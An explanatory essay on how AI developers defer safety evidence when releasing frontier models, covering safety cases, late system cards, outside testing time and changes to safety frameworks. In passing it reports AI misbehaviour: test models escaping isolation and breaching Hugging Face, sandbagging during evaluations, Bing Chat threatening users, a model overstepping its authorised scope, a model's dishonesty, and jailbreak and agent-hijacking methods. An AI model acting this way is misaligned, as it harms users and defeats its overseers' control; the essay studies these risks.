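# How AI developers justify releasing systems before the safety evidence is in

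## What counts as safety evidence, and how can it be deferred?

AI developers test their most capable models for dangers and publish some of what they find. But they often release a model to the public or their own staff while some of the evidence for its safety is unpublished, unfinished or impossible to obtain with current methods. Deferred evidence is evidence that a decision depends on but that arrives only after the decision is made. Developers justify the deferral by citing their own risk rules, promised benefits, competitors, and forecasts of when dangers or remedies will arrive.

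OpenAI released its Astra models in September 2026. By the middle of the month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control), as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The allegation leaves open whether OpenAI did the assessments and withheld them or never did them.

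### The documents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. When a developer releases one, it usually issues a system card (or model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card rests on a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which risks it measures, the level at which it acts, and what it then does. Frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts.

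In a risk report, a developer assesses the risks of its models together, independently of any one release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites risk reports from February and August 2026, and system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. When risk reports are that far apart, a model can be in use for months before the next report covers it.

A safety case has to explain why a system's results are good enough, whereas a system card can be little more than a collection of results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. Each has four parts: an objective (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets it, evidence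 for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer applies. A safety case covers one system, whereas a framework covers the whole organisation.

Developers also need safety evidence for internal deployment, which is their own use of a model, including before any public release. Even a model still being tested can do damage outside the company. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*.

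### Three arguments for safety

A developer can argue that a model is safe enough because it lacks the dangerous ability, because its safeguards work, or because the remaining risk is acceptable.

In the inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer identifies abilities that could lead to catastrophe, consults experts to set a red line for each, and tests whether the model stays below every line. The tests need a margin because users will get more out of the model than its developer did. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus further training that uses over 10% of the computing power of the original run. Beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

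All of this assumes that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, which Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt. In experiments, models sometimes underperform during evaluations ("sandbagging"), and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A red team, which attacks a system to find flaws, may find none because it had too little access or time.

When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on its safeguards. In 2025, several companies released models with added protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer in this position needs evidence about how much effort it takes to get past the refusals and filters, whether monitoring catches the attempt, and whether the other safeguards hold when one fails. Attacks have become harder, but Bengio and colleagues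 report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and researchers have got past safety training by putting a request in the past tense. For much more capable systems, a developer might argue instead that the model would not use its dangerous abilities. That argument requires evidence about the model's dispositions, which is even harder to get.

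In an argument from acceptable risk, the developer concedes that some danger remains and compares it with a limit. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues count as unacceptable a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which is one such event in ten million years. A developer could not show that a system meets this limit from a clean record alone. If events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years of operation is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁷ per year with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 0.05, which takes a T of about 3/λ, or 30 million accident-free years. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk from a model of how the harm would occur, and the estimate is only as reliable as that model.

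Some companies avoid absolute figures and speak of marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The evidence is then a comparison, and its result depends largely on the baseline. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, many small increases in risk could add up without any single comparison showing it. Another weakness, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, is that the baseline is often a human or automated system that nobody ever formally certified. Bengio and colleagues note that there is also no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

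In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering to argue that work on frontier AI safety cases starts far too late. Engineers judge an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a test record without crashes is one piece of evidence among many. Lee and colleagues describe the obstacle to doing the same for AI. Developers train a model on vast amounts of data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover its abilities afterwards, so they have no full specification to check the design against.

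Both positions seem right about part of the evidence. A developer can filter material on biological threats out of the training data and document that before training starts. But developers can measure what a model can do only after training it, and they can collect data from the field only once people are using it. Some deferral is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse all of it.

### Four kinds of deferral

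Evidence can be missing at the time of a decision for four different reasons:

1. The developer did the test and has not published the result. Much of what developers know from internal evaluations remains undisclosed, according to Bengio and colleagues.
2. The test is not finished. To take an invented case, a developer opens a model to the public in the third week of a six-week red-teaming exercise.
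3. Nobody has defined the test or the threshold. Companies often set their risk tolerance only implicitly, through policies and practices, so that a result has no stated level to exceed.
4. The safety method does not yet exist. Buhl and colleagues write that we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

An unpublished result is the easiest problem to fix, because the work is already done. The developer knows the answer and could have acted on it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the result was good or bad, or check how the developer interpreted it. They also learn nothing from the failures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause.

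When a developer releases a model before a test is finished, it does not know the result either and is taking the risk that the result will be bad. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, the company's head of safety systems said, according to CBS News. Had OpenAI released the model before finding this out, users would have discovered the problem. Still, an unfinished test has an end date, and the developer can say beforehand which result would make it withdraw the model.

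Without a defined threshold, no result can count against the release, because nobody has said what a bad result would be. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the scores will be tempted to set it just above them.

A missing method is worse in one respect, because no amount of diligence will produce the evidence by a given date. The developer is waiting for a discovery, so its case for going ahead rests on a forecast about research. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI raised a similar problem in September 2026, when it left open whether safeguards designed today will work once AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) can understand them and plan around them (Hindustan Times, *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*).

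This ranking is rough. An unpublished test showing that a model gives real help with a pathogen is far more serious than an undefined threshold for a minor fault. It also matters whether the developer can undo the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after putting the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) up for download.

### Who has to prove what

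Much of the argument about AI regulation is about whether developers should release or withhold a model by default when safety evidence is missing.

One side wants evidence of harm before anyone restricts AI. Casper and colleagues, who disagree with this view, collect its best-known statements. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe mean little because there is no past data to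 calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask, more narrowly, that a risk meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

The worry behind these statements is that rules made without evidence may not work as intended, and training thresholds are a fair example. Some governance regimes impose stricter duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. Bengio and colleagues say that this may undermine such thresholds. Because major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as they also note, a bad rule could remain in force for some time.

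The other side asks for evidence of safety before release. This is the default in a safety case, where Buhl and colleagues treat the system as unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. Casper and colleagues instead criticize the evidence that the first side wants to wait for. Companies disclose selectively. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them work for, or take money from, the firms that regulation would affect. Unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate of 28% per launch, since 0.72 to the ninth power is about 0.05.

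Their remedy distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. The three authors accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those produce the evidence. They list fifteen, including registration of frontier models, internal and third-party risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They answer the complaint that this would burden developers by saying that the major companies have already publicly committed to some of the most burdensome measures. Another complaint is that paperwork leads to bans. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded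 lawmakers, as evidence is meant to do.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to create doubt, and note that Bommasani's article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. Policymakers should know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison also has limits. Hiscott (2025) concedes in *Smokescreen*, an essay that otherwise takes their side, that some leading figures in AI draw attention to the dangers of their own products, which cigarette makers generally did not do.

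The process rules are the stronger part of the case. They would do the most to address results that developers leave unpublished and tests they leave unfinished, and someone who wants high standards only for highly committal policy has little reason to oppose them. A requirement that a model pass safety tests before release is a substantive rule, and by the paper's own argument, thin evidence can count against adopting it. Defending it requires a further premise, roughly that a wrongful release does more harm than a wrongful delay. This is plausible for catastrophic and irreversible harms but much less so for ordinary ones.

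Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In July 2026, the UN panel described the risk of waiting more starkly, saying that by the time the evidence is clear, the chance to act on it may have passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

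Both versions address governments, and a developer is in a different position. It holds the test results, decides how much testing to pay for, and sets the release date. Competition limits that freedom, since a company that delays for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. But a developer that cites the dilemma to justify releasing now is applying an argument about regulation to its own decision. The dilemma is not symmetrical for a developer, because it can gather the evidence itself.

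The evidence can also change faster than the documents that summarise it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, using material published before December 2025, wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that review and co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all occurred together in a real system over the summer. The Hindustan Times reported that the panel was particularly concerned about the breach of Hugging Face.

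## How often is safety evidence missing or late when a model is released?

Nobody seems to have counted how many models the leading American developers released before publishing the safety documents for them. The evidence consists of individual cases, which may overrepresent lapses because critics have more reason to write about a missing system card than about one published on time.

### Late and missing system cards

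The table lists seven releases from 2025 and early 2026. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) is the source for OpenAI's Deep Research and the start of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. The dates of the later Gemini 3 cards come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which lists when Google last updated each card, so a card may have been published before the date shown.

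| Model | Release | Safety document | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | System card, some weeks later | Weeks | None reported |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks | The report was "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No separate card | No card planned | "Not a frontier model" |
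| Google Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None | None needed |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None | None needed |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | February 2026 | 19 February 2026, within the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Under three weeks | Google's framework did not require a new evaluation |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None | None needed |

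Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards would follow. A week later Google still had not published them. When the document came out, critics complained that it had too little detail for anyone to assess the risks.

If Google's account is right, it had finished the tests but not published the results. It had promised to publish them. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art, including the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul pledge exempts information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion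 to the benefit to society.

The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from these pledges set no deadline, so Google could say that it was late but had not broken its word. British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among Gemini 2.5's testers. In April, it had not answered a question about whether the institute had tested the model. The lawmakers' position seems stronger, because one purpose of the reports was to disclose a model's limitations, and people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no report to consult.

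A safety document can also be published on time but contain too little information. Google published a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in the month of its release, but the blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 3* that the report withheld key information or made it hard to understand. A company can also owe documents other than a system card, such as the risk assessments in the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI.

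### "Only a preview" and "not a frontier model"

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview, and in May 2025 it said that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version. Waiting was partly reasonable, because a preview model can change within weeks and a long report on a version about to be replaced may not be worth the work. But the White House pledge covered public releases, and the public could already use the preview, including anyone looking for help with a cyberattack.

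Google's later conduct also weakens the excuse. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced Gemini 3 Pro as a preview too, and the company made it available across a range of its products that day. This time Google published a model card, dated 18 November 2025, and a separate report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

OpenAI gave a stronger justification for releasing GPT-4.1 without a separate system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier, so it would not get one. The White House pledge applied only to models more powerful than the current state of the art, and OpenAI released the o3 and o4-mini models, with a system card, in the same month. On a literal reading, the pledge did not cover GPT-4.1.

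OpenAI itself classified GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model." But GPT-4.1 outperformed some existing models at programming, and a model that is unremarkable overall can still be strong in the one area that matters for a particular danger. A few published test results would have let outsiders check the classification. Without them, readers have to take it on trust.

### The Deep Think dispute

In February 2026 Google released a major upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses more computing power to reason about a question before answering. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, listed benchmark scores, including 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, but no safety results. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra could use the upgraded version the day it was announced.

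Nathan Calvin, a critic, asked where the system card was. He warned that scrutinizing companies that disclose risks, but not those that disclose nothing, creates a bad incentive. Google first issued a statement that it had to correct. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger thezvi, Google then said that the added capability did not trigger its safety framework, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them shortly.

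Google had treated earlier versions of Deep Think differently. The Gemini 2.5 version had its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google did a full safety review of that version because it differed so much from its predecessors, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. In November 2025, Google gave the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think to safety testers before releasing it to subscribers.

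Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the reasoning behind "the earlier evaluation still applies". Google sets an alert threshold some way below each critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. It tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability.

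This inference is reasonable when the earlier model was below the alert threshold and there has been no big jump in capability since. The first condition didn't hold for cyberattacks, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. The second was doubtful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the upgrade was built on, scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which Google's chief executive described as more than double Gemini 3 Pro's result. ARC-AGI-2 is a puzzle test and doesn't measure danger, but a jump of that size is a good reason to test again.

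Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focused on the wrong issue. He argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power a user spends on each question, and that anyone willing to build the surrounding software could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He wanted developers to measure what every model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing power. The original evaluation would then cover most of what a mode like Deep Think could do.

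Brown's proposal is good, but it doesn't excuse the missing results. If outsiders could already match Google's software, as thezvi replied, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro under those conditions when it released the model. Otherwise, the upgrade needed its own tests. Making an expensive technique available at the press of a button also helps people who could not have built it. Both men assumed at the time that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Google had not yet published any evaluation.

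The results were reassuring when they came. Google DeepMind tested mainly the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found the model below every critical capability level. In the cyber tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google counted the cost of the extra computing. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro but still below the alert threshold. On one of those tasks, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

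So Google was probably right about the risk, but for up to three weeks only Google could know that, and even afterwards outsiders had only a summary. For more detail on the evaluations, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report from the previous November. That report can explain the methods, but it has no results for this model because it came out three months earlier.

### A count of Chinese releases

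SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express. Nine of those results, covering 1.1% of the total, were available at or before launch, and the other 22 came after release.

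SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model, on matters such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had evaluated the model. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks (Arab48, *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين*, 2026), but a reader cannot connect that statement to a result for any particular release.

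For the 3.6% figure, SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not apply a main model's safety result to the others. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, that counts as one disclosure in eight. The total also includes 116 research models, for which a missing safety result may matter less than for the 741 product models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

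A model may have been tested even if no result is published under its name. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them as medium risk, but most of the institute's reported results are anonymised, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymised results may help the developer, but users can't use them to choose between models.

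Outside testers sometimes supply safety evidence that a developer has not reported. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads. Z.ai had not reported any results on agent security.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so we cannot conclude from its count that Chinese developers disclose less. A separate finding was that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is probably more telling, and it avoids the problem of model sizes.

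### How long outside testers had

Developers also give some models to outside organisations for testing before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have made public, with quotations from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did much of the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the figures below deserve some caution. METR, which appears several times, is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

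| Model | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One-week window |
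| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Outside evaluators had longer documented access to GPT-5 than to any other recent model. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results 17 working days later, on 1 August, six days before the release. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

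Published figures don't establish whether outside testing time has fallen sharply. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, while its outside testers had roughly two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before launch. These figures cover whole testing programmes, and no one has published how long each expert had. They also may not be typical, because many models had outside testing of undisclosed length.

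Some testers had little to work with. For GPT-4.5, METR had seven days with an earlier version of the model, so its findings applied to the released version only to the extent that the two behaved alike. The UK institute began its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and Anthropic itself described that work as done at "fairly short notice". A week may be enough to run existing automated tests on a new model, but it is rarely enough to design new tests after the first ones give a puzzling result.

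Lack of time seems to have been the difficulty in testing Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and decided to give no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

Apollo's decision is not evidence that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it in the system card. But Anthropic released the model without the assessment, so it evidently did not treat Apollo's approval as a condition of release. An optional outside test provides useful information, but it gives the tester little power to delay a release.

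### Scoring the companies

The *AI Safety Index*, from the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies on their overall safety practices, including disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed.

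The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic led partly because it was relatively transparent. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers.

These grades are expert opinions, so they depend on which experts were chosen. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. All three companies with failing grades had ignored the survey. Their practices may be worse than their competitors', or the reviewers may have had less information about them. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls their setting requires. This is a fair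 point about who should install the safeguards, but a company that publishes a model's weights can also publish its test results.

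## What do companies do when their own safety rules demand evidence they lack?

A company applies the threshold rules in its safety framework in four steps:

1. It tests the model for the ability, for instance by measuring how much the model helps novices with the steps towards a biological weapon.
2. It compares the result with the capability threshold, leaving a margin.
3. If the model is over the threshold, or too close to it, the company applies stronger safeguards.
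4. It decides whether those safeguards are good enough for it to release the model, use it internally or go on training it.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, set a numerical safety buffer. Anthropic was to test a model again whenever its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six short of the threshold. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be short by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. This calculation depends on knowing how quickly an ability grows with computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer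 at all.

Often the second step gives no clear answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sets its threshold at a 50% rise in novices' success at a laboratory task. Its trial finds a rise of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from −10% to 80%, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. If the rule requires safeguards unless the company can show that the model is below the threshold, the company must add them. If the rule requires safeguards only once the company can show that the model is above the threshold, the company can release the model without them.

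The choice of default also affects how well a company tests. The first rule gives the company a reason to pay for a larger trial, which might narrow the interval and spare it the cost of safeguards. Under the second rule, a small, noisy trial is more convenient.

### When doubt led to stronger safeguards

Anthropic followed the first rule in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. These protections include classifiers that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security controls against theft of the model's weights.

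Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. If Anthropic had waited for proof that Opus 4 was over the threshold, the model would have gone without the stronger safeguards for at least nine months.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. That argument is plausible, but when a company loosens a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders will wonder whether it changed the standard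 to match the security it already had.

OpenAI faced a similar doubt about Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the model would reach Critical, the top level for cyber abilities in its framework, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified the model as Critical, the first it had placed at that level. By its own later judgement, OpenAI was right to be cautious early, and waiting for a firm classification would have delayed the tighter controls by over three weeks.

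Both companies still brought their models to market, changing only the terms of release out of caution about a threshold. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after classifying it. The released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release planned for October. The model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, which was a bad result rather than an unclear one. Filters that screen users' requests do little to stop a model from overstepping on its own, which may be why OpenAI did not just add safeguards and release it.

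### When doubt led to release

When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, it took a cautious approach to one uncertainty but not to another. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it treated the model as High in cyber ability, one level below Critical, as a precaution. Its framework also provides for extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, but OpenAI held that these applied only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no firm way to measure that autonomy, and it released the model without the extra safeguards.

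When a safety rule has two conditions, a company that lacks evidence needs to decide what to assume about each. OpenAI assumed that the model met the cyber condition because it could not rule this out. It assumed that the model did not meet the autonomy condition, although its evidence there was also weak.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage, however good it is at finding software flaws. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as requiring the safeguards at the High level with or without autonomy, and alleged that OpenAI had broken California law. Whoever is right about the wording, the critics have the better argument about the evidence. If autonomy is what makes the extra safeguards necessary, a company that can't measure autonomy should assume they are necessary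 until it can.

xAI's case involved no unclear result. In 2025 the company set itself a limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty, which puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise gives as true. Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that xAI released that August, scored 71.9%.

The best defence of the release is that people use this model to write code, not to learn facts about the world, and can run the code to see whether it works. But a user who delegates a long task also relies on the model's reports about its own work, such as whether it fixed a fault or merely hid it. If xAI meant the limit only for general assistants, it should have said so in the rule beforehand. The limit was also generous, since a model could lie in almost half of the test's cases and still pass.

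### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's policy has the longest record of revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the main changes in its changelog, and the table shows those that affect what evidence the company needs and when.

| Version | In force from | Main changes to the evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tests fixed in advance, repeated at least every three months; tests for the next safety level due by the time models reach the current one |
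| 2.0 | October 2024 | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from each threshold replaces the fixed tests; the interval becomes six months; the sixfold buffer goes |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped; new thresholds added |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; risk reports every three to six months |
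| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a reminder that Anthropic may still pause if it chooses |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Risk reports may stop at a date up to 30 days before publication; automated-research threshold revised again |

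Version 2.0 was stricter because Anthropic now had to argue that a model was safely below a threshold, but looser because nobody outside the company could know in advance which test result would defeat that argument. Anthropic said it didn't specify the tests in advance because fixed tests may miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

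Anthropic also changed its safety rules after reviewing its first year under them. It had completed one round of tests three days late, so it doubled the interval between rounds to keep its teams from rushing. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led it to badly underestimate its models. It concluded from the review that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

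In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before it needed them. It dropped that promise in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because it said dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, at about the point when the original promise would have required tests for the next level. Version 2.1 did describe some higher thresholds, which showed which abilities would worry Anthropic next, but it no longer committed the company to defining the tests by a given point.

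### A threshold that became hard to rule out

In February 2026, it was unclear whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Under version 2.2 of the company's safety rules, such a model would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

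On 10 February Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had promised some months earlier to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February too, five days after releasing the model. Anthropic therefore produced much of the analysis without admitting that the rule required it.

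Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic merged its two research thresholds into one, set at the higher of the two levels, and no longer commits to the affirmative case. Anthropic had found the lower threshold the hardest to rule out, and removed it before judging that any model had crossed it. But it replaced a duty that depended on its own verdict with regular reports that cover sabotage whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

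The new threshold has also been hard to define. Under Version 3.4, it is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9²).

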